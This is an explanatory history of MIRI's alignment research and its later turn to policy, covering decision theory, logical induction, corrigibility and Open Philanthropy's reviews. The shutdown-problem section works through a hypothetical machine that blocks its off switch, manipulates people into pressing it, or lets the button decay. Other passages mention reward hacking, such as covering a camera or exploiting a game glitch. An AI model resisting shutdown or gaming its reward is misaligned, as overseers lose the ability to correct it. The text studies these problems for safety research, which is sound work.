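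### Two identical programs in a prisoner's dilemma

A deterministic program will take exactly one action, but to choose well it has to compare that action with others, which means working out what would happen if it did something its own code rules out. Soares and Fallenstein point out that nobody had a satisfactory general method for this, and illustrate the problem with a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself.

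Each program either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 points and the other gets nothing. Neither can affect what the other does, but each knows that both run the same code.

A program that uses standard causal reasoning treats its twin's move as fixed, because nothing the program does can change it. Defecting then earns 3 points instead of 2 if the twin cooperates, and 1 point instead of nothing if the twin defects, so both programs defect and get 1 point each. But identical programs make identical moves, so one could never have gotten 3 points while the other got nothing. The only possible results were 2 points each and 1 point each, and causal reasoning led both programs to the worse one.

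One might tell the program to assume that its copy will do whatever it does. Soares and Fallenstein ask what should count as a copy. The other program might use the same method but be written in a different language, or it might make the same move only 98 per cent of the time. If the program treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, then in the 98 per cent case cooperating earns 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 points on average, while defecting earns 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the chance of a match is above 75 per cent.

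But treating choices as evidence gives bad advice in other cases. Suppose a gene causes both a disease and a taste for chewing gum, and gum itself is harmless. People who chew gum are more often ill, so someone who treats the choice as evidence will give up gum, although this does not prevent the disease. A good theory must count the connection between the two programs and ignore the one between gum and illness. In 2016, Soares reported that he and Fallenstein had found a simple rule that did better than causal reasoning in a problem like the twins' and better than evidential reasoning in medical cases like this one. The rule relies on a diagram of what depends on what, but the two researchers had acknowledged in the agenda that they had no general account of how one program's output depends logically on another's.

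Mihály Bárász and colleagues took a different approach in 2014 by letting the programs read each other's code. One of their programs, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, the same theorem that prevents a machine from trusting itself. Let X be "both programs cooperate". If T proves X, each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so X is true. This reasoning can be carried out in T, so T proves "if T proves X, then X". By Löb's theorem, T then proves X, so both programs cooperate.

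The result holds even if the two programs have different code, as long as each can prove the relevant facts about the other. FairBot also never cooperates with a defector, provided that T proves only true statements. Its weakness is that it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 points when it could have had 3. Bárász and colleagues designed a more prudent program that defects in this case and gets 3. As Soares and Fallenstein say, the work showed that programs can cooperate robustly in a single round without being open to exploitation. It did not supply a general theory of decisions, because most agents cannot read and analyse the code of whoever they are dealing with.

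### Probabilities for facts that nobody has worked out

The twin problem requires a program to consider what would follow if its own code produced a different output, even though a different output is logically impossible. Ordinary probability theory can't represent such suppositions. Soares and Fallenstein explain why with the example of a box containing a complicated machine. A ball dropped into the top comes out of one of two chutes at the bottom. A person who doesn't know which machine is in the box can assign probabilities to the two chutes. But once the person knows exactly how the machine works, probability theory treats which chute the ball will come out of as known too, however long it would take to work out.

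This follows from the rule that if statement A implies statement B, then B must be at least as probable as A. A theorem follows from the axioms, so anyone who is certain of the axioms must also be certain of the theorem, however long its shortest proof is. The rule also requires the probability that some uncalculated digit of pi is 5 to be either 0 or 1, though a sensible person would say one in ten.

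One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers objected that only some probability distributions have this property. Soares agreed but replied that the others are useless for reasoning about logic. Someone could assign unrelated probabilities to a statement and its negation, but the statements would then be just labels. He wanted to weaken the rule while keeping enough of it to be useful.

By 2016, MIRI's researchers had two methods that each did part of this. One kept probabilities consistent with logical relations the reasoner already knew, so the probabilities of two claims known to exclude each other never added up to more than 1. The other learned from patterns, so after seeing many digits of pi it would assign equal probability to 5 and 3 for a distant digit. The simple ways of doing these two things were incompatible. Later that year, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues achieved both with a method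 called logical induction.

Logical induction resembles a market in which each mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is proved. The share's price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement. Imaginary traders look for mispriced shares, each using a rule that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money.

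This requirement covers both logical consistency and statistical patterns. If shares in a statement and its negation cost 60 cents each, a trader can sell both for $1.20 and pay out at most a dollar. If the price of "this digit is 5" stays at 15 cents over a long series of distant digits, and a tenth of them turn out to be 5, a trader who keeps selling earns about 5 cents per share. Prices that allow this indefinitely violate the requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet the requirement, and that its probabilities eventually become consistent with one another. It can also assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own future probabilities while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

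The guarantees hold in the long run, but nobody can use them to judge how far to trust a particular probability on a particular day. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Soares had answered a similar complaint about an earlier method by pointing out that existing theories of ideal learning could not be computed at all, so even an extremely slow algorithm was progress.

One reviewer raised a harder objection for a safety programme, arguing that a system can overlook some pattern and still be perfectly safe if it is suitably unsure of itself. The reviewer thought the earlier method's guarantees were more about how well a system would eventually reason than about whether it would be safe. Soares justified the work by arguing that nobody can make a machine's reasoning dependable without understanding what good reasoning is. This argument depends on the claim that theory must come first.

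### A machine that does not mind the off switch

Soares and Fallenstein also wanted machines that would accept correction. They thought penalising deception would not be enough, since a clever machine would look for deceptive acts that the definition did not cover. They wanted a machine with no incentive to deceive. To study this, MIRI's researchers used a small test case called the shutdown problem. The task is to give a machine preferences that make it shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press.

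Suppose a machine's expected score for its task is 10 points. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, there is a 50% chance that its operators will press the button. The effort of blocking the button lowers the machine's score by 1 point, as does the effort of tricking someone into pressing it. The designers must decide how many points the machine gets for shutting down after a press. The table gives the machine's expected score for each choice.

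| Value of the task | Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | **9** | −1 |
| 10 | 20 | 15 | 9 | **19** |
| 10 | 10 | **10** | 9 | 9 |
| 14 | 10 | 12 | **13** | 9 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 | 5 | **9** |

Suppose a machine's task is worth about 10 points. If being shut down is worth nothing, the machine blocks the shutdown button, and if it is worth 20 points, the machine arranges to be shut down. Setting the shutdown value at exactly 10 prevents both only while the task is still worth about 10. If the task's expected value rises to 14, the machine blocks the button, and if it falls to 6, the machine gets the button pressed.

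Armstrong's indifference method sets the value of shutting down equal to what the machine would have expected to earn if nobody had pressed the button. A machine that expects 14 points from its task therefore expects 14 whether or not anyone presses the button. Blocking the button or causing a press would each take effort and leave it with 13, so it has no reason to do either, however well or badly its task is going.

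The gap in the method is that the machine also has no reason to keep the button working, since it in effect plans as if nobody will ever press it. Suppose the button's wiring needs repairs that would lower the machine's score by 1 point. Its expected score is 13 points if it makes the repairs and 14 if it doesn't, so it lets the wiring decay. Similarly, if it builds other machines to help with its task, it has no reason to give them an off switch, because that takes effort and brings it no benefit.

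In their 2015 paper on corrigibility, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong wanted a machine that would preserve its shutdown behaviour when it modified itself or built other machines, a stronger requirement than indifference. They did not find a proposal that met all their requirements. The paper described a real problem precisely enough for others to work on, but it offered no solution that engineers could implement.

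### What Open Philanthropy's reviewers concluded

Open Philanthropy examined this research in 2016 while deciding whether to fund it. It asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous eighteen months. Four were about logical uncertainty, including the still unpublished work on logical induction, and the fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's work in HOL. None was about decision theory or corrigibility. Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers of the papers. Its four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, also reviewed them. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer who had earlier worked on AI safety at FHI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

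The reviewers thought most of the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with Fallenstein and Kumar's paper the main exception. Open Philanthropy said its advisers' overall impression was that the total output was comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. It concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it might support. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. Its advisers agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) produced transformative AI within twenty years.

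Among the advisers, Steinhardt and Amodei had already challenged Yudkowsky in 2013, and Christiano had collaborated with MIRI. Christiano had thought about these topics the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. The outside reviewers were not much more enthusiastic than the advisers. One liked the general area and thought MIRI's researchers were clever, but was not excited by the particular problems they had chosen.

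MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. This was a fair warning, because in an unfamiliar field stating a problem well may take longer than solving it, and a reader of finished papers may not see that effort. But it also left donors with no obvious way to tell good work from bad.

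Open Philanthropy recommended giving MIRI $500,000, rather than the $1.5 million a year for two years that would have allowed it to hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy wanted to support a variety of approaches, acknowledged that its assessment might be wrong, and credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention. But it also criticized MIRI for having little experience of machine learning, and believed that MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem.

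Soares agreed that practical AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that people would probably not have a strong, principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned. But he thought aligning such systems without that understanding would be harder than the advisers expected, and that basic research was more likely than they believed to change which kind of advanced AI people built first.

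A year later, Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives two main reasons. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large one to MIRI no longer looked like such a strong endorsement. It remained sceptical of the research on balance, but was more confident that the work had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. One favourable review had made a large difference, which shows how few people Open Philanthropy considered qualified to judge the work.

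### Dewey's doubts and the replies

In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, Dewey (2017) discussed the part of MIRI's agenda that covers self-trust, decision theory, logical uncertainty and how an agent models the world. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI system if they had no description of how it worked that gave them confidence in it. But he doubted that this research would supply such a description.

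Dewey put the chance that the research would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20 per cent, even if it reached maturity and there was little other work on alignment. Taking other approaches into account, he lowered this to around 10 per cent. His main reason for doubt was the lack of precedents. The best-known complete theory of an ideal agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which describes an agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Dewey knew of no case where anyone had used AIXI, or any similar theory, to predict or fix a problem in a real AI system.

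He also thought a promising theory would have won more support from AI researchers. He did not think MIRI's unusual style and position outside universities explained their lack of interest, because they had shown much more interest in MIRI's other problems, such as corrigibility. He did believe such factors had limited interest among philosophers, few of whom had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, though he was fairly sure it was a significant advance.

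Dewey preferred an alternative that drew heavily on Christiano's writing, in which developers would train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Christiano argued that such a system would not need a perfect understanding of human values, because even a crude model of people is enough to predict that they would not approve of being killed. He thought a system that was roughly right would ask its users what to do and avoid manipulating them, and their answers could then correct its remaining errors. Dewey accepted that some failures might appear only in very capable systems, but he expected at least some informative ones to appear earlier.

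Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test because it combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. He gave the work of Shannon and Turing and the use of Bayesian probability in machine learning as better examples of useful theory. He compared the mistakes he feared to a decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language should mark the end of a piece of text. The decision seemed minor at the time but was still a major source of security flaws decades later.

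He also said that advanced AI would not need to be free of bugs or literally proven safe. If a design had a serious flaw, he thought the system would most likely not work, or its developers might easily see that it was misaligned. He worried that a careful team might recognise the problem and be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. This is closer to Amodei's position in 2013 than Yudkowsky's example of the smiling machine had been. On this view, early theory is valuable because it would save time later, so its value depends partly on how much time the team has.

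Another commenter suspected that Christiano's approach looked more promising only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that his approach was easier to criticise because it was more concrete, and that he was already writing code. He added that MIRI would eventually face many of the same difficulties. For instance, a system based on logical induction would have reliability problems similar to those of machine learning.

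Dewey still thought the research was worth some support even if it had only a 10 per cent chance of success, since few others were likely to fund it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether its approach deserved more.

### Technical work that was not agent foundations

Someone could accept the technical-first view and still reject MIRI's mathematics. In 2016, Amodei, Olah, Christiano, Steinhardt and others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out problems that researchers could study in existing machine learning systems. Most of the group had no part in MIRI, but several had just reviewed its papers. Three of the problems were how to stop a system from causing harmful side effects, earning its reward by cheating and exploring in dangerous ways. The others were how people can supervise a system when they have time to check only a little of what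 it does, and how a system can cope with situations unlike those in its training.

The approach differs in that engineers can test solutions by experiment. For example, a household robot that gets a reward whenever its camera sees no mess can earn the reward by covering the camera. An engineer can build a small version of this situation, try several solutions and measure which works best. Nobody could do that with the Löbian obstacle in 2016, because no existing system reasoned about its successors by proving theorems.

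When MIRI announced its own machine learning agenda that year, it gave a fair account of how the two strategies differed. In its original agenda, MIRI had started with the long-term problems that people understood least, since these seemed likely to need the most work and to change how researchers saw everything else. Amodei, Olah and colleagues started with those that applied most directly to existing systems, since these were easiest to connect to other research. MIRI planned to spend about half its time on the new agenda, which it thought would be more useful if advanced AI arrived fairly soon and grew out of current methods.

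*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, lists eight topics for this new programme. Several overlap with those of Amodei, Olah and colleagues, but the MIRI team wanted stronger guarantees, such as a system that makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. They also ruled out any method that works only because the system is ignorant of some fact or has not thought of some strategy, because greater ability can then make the system behave worse. For example, if a learner that gets points in a video game becomes clever enough to find a glitch that gives it a very high score, it will exploit the glitch and stop playing the game as its designers intended.

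Two of the eight topics offer different ways to handle uncertainty about what people want. MIRI's example is a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and must decide whether to cook the cat. One approach is to train the robot to notice that it can't tell from its experience whether cats are food, and to ask. The other is to teach it a narrow concept of food that leaves out doubtful cases, because a robot that overlooks some ingredients does less harm than one that cooks a pet. Both ideas start from how machines learn concepts from examples, and neither requires a complete theory of rational agents.

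By 2016 the technical-first view supported at least three research programmes, whose proponents disagreed about what advanced AI would be like. If it resembled the neural networks of the time, experiments on those networks were a good place to start. The case for general theory was stronger if advanced AI took another form, or if its dangers appeared only at levels of ability nobody could yet test.

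### Where the mathematics stands in 2025 and 2026

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are products of deep learning. So far, Open Philanthropy's advisers look closer to right about what kind of AI would come first than Soares, who hoped that basic research might change the path. This does not show whether he was right that such systems are hard to align without a principled understanding of how they reason.

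Work on self-trust has continued, but researchers no longer assume that an agent must prove everything it relies on. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents preserve their own properties over time. It credits Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Removing the obstacle does not show that such agents will approve successors like themselves, and Armstrong did not prove that they will. *Understanding Trust* sketches some basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. These results use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation.

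Self-modification with proofs has also attracted interest outside MIRI. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Amin argues that progress in program verification and large language models is a reason to reconsider programs that can inspect and change themselves while they run. She proposes that every change come with a proof, so that programmers could establish properties of the whole system even as its code changes. The method suits requirements that a programmer can state exactly, such as never overwriting a certain file, but nobody has yet stated what a language model should value in a form that a proof could use.

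## Why MIRI put mathematics before strategy in 2013, and why it later turned to policy

Judging by what they wrote and said in 2013 and 2014, MIRI's leaders seem to have concentrated on mathematics mostly as a division of labour, leaving strategy to people better placed to study it. Yudkowsky's reasons were closer to a judgement that strategy mattered less. A division of labour can change with circumstances, and about ten years later MIRI made policy its first priority.

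MIRI (2013) explained in a post, *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, that it would do less public outreach and shift its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. The decision followed dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders. MIRI had already passed its courses in clear thinking to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. It doubted that more outreach would achieve much, and thought that FHI and the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge could do it with a prestige that MIRI could not match.

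### Expository, strategic and Friendly AI research

MIRI sorted its research into three kinds. Expository research organises and explains ideas that experts have shared only in conversation or on mailing lists. Strategic research is about how the future is likely to unfold and what people can do now to improve it. Friendly AI research deals with the technical problems of designing a machine that can improve itself and still keep humane values. The boundary between the last two was not always clear. Muehlhauser noted in MIRI's review of 2013 that Yudkowsky had labelled his strategic work on the intelligence explosion an open problem in Friendly AI.

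Within Friendly AI research, MIRI separated philosophy problems from mathematics problems. Philosophy problems are those that people are still too confused about to state precisely, such as how to work out what humanity would value if it knew more and thought more clearly. Mathematics problems are precise enough for a mathematician to start work on, such as the Löbian obstacle.

MIRI hoped that researchers would in time turn all the philosophy problems into mathematics, as others had done with earlier problems. For example, information was a vague idea until Shannon found a way to measure it in 1948. In his theory, a message with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. Similarly, Moshe Tennenholtz took Douglas Hofstadter's idea that players who know they reason alike should cooperate, and made it precise for programs that can read each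 other's code. Work on FairBot continued this research.

MIRI put mathematics ahead of both philosophy and strategy, but probably not because it thought mathematics was more important. No machine could be friendly without an answer to the question of which goals it should have, and that was still a philosophy problem. MIRI gave this question a lower priority because good work on it was hard to buy and would get less attention from academics. It gave the same two reasons for spending less on strategy.

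### Why strategy got less of the budget

MIRI believed that more good strategic research would be highly valuable. But very few people had the knowledge and analytic ability to contribute, and others found it hard to catch up because the experts had not clearly written up most of their analysis.

Part of this was a shortage of writing rather than talent. Muehlhauser reported in his review that MIRI and FHI had an unusually large backlog of finished strategic research that they had never explained clearly, and that explaining it would take less effort than doing new research. Yet MIRI had chosen not to invest much in expository work in 2013, because it thought that its existing papers, a coming survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, and Bostrom's book would make the subject accessible enough to new researchers.

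MIRI also claimed a comparative advantage in Friendly AI research. Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical theory, and the institute's workshops had made it a hub for people interested in the subject. Comparative advantage is a reason to divide work between groups regardless of which part matters more, and it holds only while another group is doing the other part.

The remaining reason was that academics would engage more readily with mathematics than with strategic research. Strategic research crossed several disciplines, involved a lot of speculation, and depended on assumptions that other researchers might reject, such as the orthogonality thesis. A mathematician could quickly understand a clearly stated problem and enjoy working on it without thinking it important for the world. When MIRI posted a draft of one result on its blog, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist,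 commented on it within hours.

The year's experience only partly supported this reason. In his review of the technical work, Muehlhauser counted 35 researchers at MIRI's five workshops, 15 of them with doctorates and three with university faculty posts. They later did less independent work on Friendly AI than he had hoped. He also found that people who treated the problems just as interesting mathematics could spend all day on something very close to MIRI's interests and produce nothing it could use. Most of the progress came from people who had Friendly AI in mind, so mathematicians who did not share MIRI's assumptions could take part, but their help was less useful.

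The new focus was cheap to try. MIRI expected a small workshop to cost about $5,000, and it wanted to use several of them to learn how best to produce this research before it hired anyone.

### Muehlhauser's reasons and Yudkowsky's

Yudkowsky gave a much simpler explanation at the October 2013 meeting with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei. According to MIRI's transcript, he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem of friendliness and that he did not expect this to change. MIRI's mission was therefore to solve the problem itself, by finding people who could map the theoretical obstacles and enough money to pay them.

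Muehlhauser agreed that nobody else would make the technical progress, but he was less sure than Yudkowsky how events would unfold, and he had mostly different reasons for changing his mind at the start of 2013. He thought people could learn some strategic facts only by trying to design a friendly AI. One was how many designs close to a friendly one would be worse than an AI that turned everything into paperclips. A paperclip AI would kill everyone, but an AI whose values were almost right might keep people alive in terrible conditions. If such designs are common, a near miss could be worse than not trying. He also wanted to know how much extra work a friendly AI would take once people knew how to build a general one. He did not expect anyone to find out "from a philosopher's chair".

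His next reason was that technical problems attracted highly intelligent researchers more easily than strategic problems did, and he wanted those researchers to think about strategy too. He was starting a reading group on the nearly complete draft of *Superintelligence* and recruiting workshop participants to join it. Steinhardt thought this view of talent was too simple, because people have different skills and mathematicians might not have the most useful ones. His objection seems stronger for strategy than for theory, since an ability to prove theorems is little evidence of good judgement about governments or companies.

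Muehlhauser added that MIRI had spent most of its history on strategy, community-building and rationality training, and that other groups, including FHI, were now doing these things. He saw the mathematics partly as a way to learn about strategy and recruit people to work on it. Yudkowsky saw the mathematics as the task itself, and would have had the same reason to do it even if nobody had been working on strategy.

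### The strategic work that MIRI kept and gave away

MIRI kept studying strategy in 2013. Carl Shulman, one of its researchers, planned to spend nearly the whole year on it, and Yudkowsky spent most of January to March on the intelligence explosion. MIRI's public strategic and expository work that year consisted of eight papers, four book chapters, 23 analytical blog posts and 16 expert interviews. Shulman and Bostrom wrote about selecting embryos for intelligence, and Muehlhauser wrote about when AI might arrive and how well policymakers would handle it. MIRI's staff also spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts of *Superintelligence*.

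Muehlhauser acknowledged that this work had settled little. Some of it weakly confirmed MIRI's existing views, and the rest took only small steps towards testing them. He thought it might take ten doctoral theses to produce evidence that favoured one answer to an important strategic question over another by two to one. Evidence of that strength would move someone who thought a sudden intelligence explosion 50 per cent likely to 67 per cent, and someone who started at 20 per cent to 33 per cent. Strategic research was therefore hard to buy, partly because even able researchers would struggle to get the evidence.

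He concluded that the subject needed more researchers, and planned to publish short project descriptions for graduate students and a reading guide to Bostrom's book. But he did not think MIRI should run large strategic projects itself. Expert interviews had met some of his aims with far less work than analytical posts. Each interview took only a few hours of staff time, while the longer posts took between 10 and 60 hours.

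In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI said it would finish a few strategic projects and then leave most strategic work to FHI, with help from CSER and the Future of Life Institute at MIT if they hired researchers. It would also leave most outreach to others, including those three institutes and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and put more of its own effort into Friendly AI.

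Muehlhauser, who wrote the plan, said events had made him more confident in this direction. He said MIRI had made progress on many fronts and did not feel close to running out of problems. Other groups had succeeded at outreach, and MIRI had heard that AI researchers were now asking what technical work they and their students could do. This was good evidence of demand for a research agenda but weaker evidence that MIRI had the right one, since MIRI was judging its own progress and Open Philanthropy's reviewers were much less impressed two years later.

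The division also depended on other organisations doing the work MIRI left to them. FHI was already studying strategy, but it did not set up its governance programme until 2017, and MIRI was unsure in its plan whether CSER and the Future of Life Institute would hire anyone. But MIRI could hardly have done everything itself, since at the end of 2013 it had five full-time staff, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher among them.

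### The research programme that failed

In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to new, mostly unpublished research directions. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors. This can produce a very capable system without anyone understanding how it works. MIRI hoped to find another foundation for AI that was practical to build on, easier to align, and more transparent in its reasoning.

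Soares reported in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought general AI might arrive. MIRI had kept most of the work private, so outsiders could not easily tell which of his explanations was right.

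Lack of money does not explain the failure. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 and received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy.

Work on agent foundations, the mathematics MIRI had chosen in 2013, continued alongside the 2017 project that failed. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant published a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering. But in 2016 Soares had given the chance to change what kind of AI people would build first as a reason to support basic research. The 2017 project was MIRI's most direct attempt to do that, and after 2020 that reason was much weaker.

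After MIRI gave up its own approach, its research leaders remained pessimistic about most other proposals for alignment and spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

### From alignment research to a campaign for a halt

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. In the communications strategy that followed, it said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide. It said nothing less would prevent a misaligned machine from destroying humanity.

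Until shortly before it turned to policy, MIRI had put more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, which it knew would be very hard to reach and enforce. It changed its mind because it had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and policymakers took the risk of extinction more seriously after the release of ChatGPT than it had expected. It still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

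Yudkowsky and Soares took the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* non-fiction list, according to MIRI (2025). Some journalists called it essential and others dismissed it. MIRI says that several members of the US Congress told it the book had influenced their thinking, but that it does not know how far this will lead to action.

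MIRI also returned to strategic research, now with a dedicated team. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four courses the world might take. One is to continue with light regulation much as today, and another is for countries to hold each other back by threatening sabotage. The report finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every course except one, in which countries build the ability to stop dangerous AI work and then agree to a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes terms for such an agreement, which would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using current, safe AI applications.

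MIRI's 2026 budget reflected its turn to policy. The institute expected to spend about $8 million, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, which included most of its governance work. It still supported a small amount of technical alignment work. Donors supported the new direction. The 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million, short of its $6 million target, but MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports later gifts of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor.

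In October 2026 Soares, by then MIRI's president, personally estimated a more than 50 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026). He wanted governments to halt the training of general-purpose systems and researchers to work on specialised ones instead, for uses such as cancer research.

### Which of the 2013 reasons still applied

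The argument about academic interest no longer helped once MIRI turned to policy. A mathematician could work on the Löbian obstacle without believing in the danger, but a government is unlikely to give up a valuable technology unless it thinks the danger is real. The government need not accept MIRI's whole case, because Scher and colleagues also argue for their proposed agreement on the grounds that superintelligence could destabilise international politics or help people with malicious aims.

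Strategic research had also become easier to buy, partly because the questions had changed. In 2013 MIRI was asking how fast an intelligence explosion would be, and there was hardly any evidence about this. By 2025 its governance team was asking whether inspectors could monitor the computing power that advanced AI needs, and what laws such monitoring would require. Engineers and lawyers can make progress on these questions without first settling how an intelligence explosion would go.

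One MIRI staff member added a dissenting note to the 2024 update, accepting a short-term push on policy but arguing that MIRI's comparative advantage over the longer term was in research. The case for this was weaker than it had been in 2014, when only MIRI offered full-time jobs in Friendly AI research. By the 2020s the leading AI companies had their own safety teams, although MIRI thought most alignment proposals were unpromising.

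Muehlhauser had hoped that technical work would yield strategic knowledge, such as how much harder it was to build a friendly AI than a general one. Through that work, MIRI's leaders came to believe that a friendly AI was too hard to build in the time left. MIRI's failure is limited evidence for this, though, because Soares could not say how much of it was due to the difficulty of the problem and how much to MIRI's methods.

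MIRI believed throughout that alignment is very hard. In 2013 this was a reason to start on the theory early. MIRI now says that its efforts failed to prevent the present emergency, and that development should stop until someone has solved the problem. If the theory needs another thirty years of work at the present pace and superintelligence is ten years away, doubling the pace would still leave the theory five years late, but a twenty-year halt would give researchers enough time. If the theory needs only five more years, neither measure is necessary. MIRI's case for a halt therefore depends on the same belief about difficulty as its earlier case for mathematics.

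Yudkowsky had to change his mind about strategy as well as the timetable. He now supports a halt, the kind of plan he rejected in his chapter on global risk in favour of local strategies. Someone would also have to solve alignment during the halt, and MIRI now leaves most of that technical work to others, as it once did with strategy.

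## Macrostrategy at the Future of Humanity Institute

The strategic research that MIRI left to FHI in 2014 was part of a broader subject that FHI came to call macrostrategy, the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term prospects. Sandberg recalls that the name appeared only in the institute's later years. But FHI had always assumed that people could study such distant outcomes with some rigour and learn something that would help them decide what to do now, and its researchers spent much of their time finding out how far this was true.

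Macrostrategy differs from forecasting because a forecast does not show which outcome to want. FHI also did forecasting, and pioneered surveys of experts on the future of AI. But even if everyone agreed on when computers would be ten times faster, they would still have to decide whether sooner or later would be better. Bostrom said in a 2014 talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, that his best guess was later. Faster computers would probably bring AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare, and might let people build it while understanding it less well.

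Bostrom first wanted to know whether the world needed more or less of something, such as economic growth, even if nobody yet knew how to change it. He left for later the questions of what an official could do about it and how much good each pound from a donor would achieve. For example, he imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that staff no longer have to enter each address by hand. The list makes everybody's work slightly easier, but if its main long-term effect is to bring advanced AI a little closer before people are ready, the secretary may have made the world worse in expectation.

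### What a tiny reduction in risk is worth

Such remote effects matter to Bostrom because of the size of the future. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second war prevents later generations from existing.

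Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), put numbers on this. He supposed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If a life lasts about a century, the number of future lives is

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

One millionth of a percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, so reducing the risk of losing this future by that amount saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, or a hundred million. The reduction would almost certainly make no difference. Its expected value is large only because it has a one in a hundred million chance of saving all 10¹⁶ lives.

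The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a future life counts as much as a present one even if the person might never exist. Someone who sees no loss in people never being born can reject the calculation. Bostrom also offers reasons that do not depend on these assumptions, including a duty to pass on what earlier generations built and loyalty to the shared project of human history, an idea he takes from the philosopher Robert Adams. These reasons support avoiding a catastrophe, but they do not provide a number like 10¹⁶, so they cannot show that avoiding one outweighs nearly everything else.

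Bostrom derived a rule of thumb from the numbers, which he called maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Survival is not enough, because humanity might stay permanently far below its potential, or machines without consciousness might replace people and leave a rich world with nobody to enjoy it. He distinguished maxipok from the better-known rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. No action can rule out extinction, so a person who followed that rule should assume extinction is coming and enjoy the time left.

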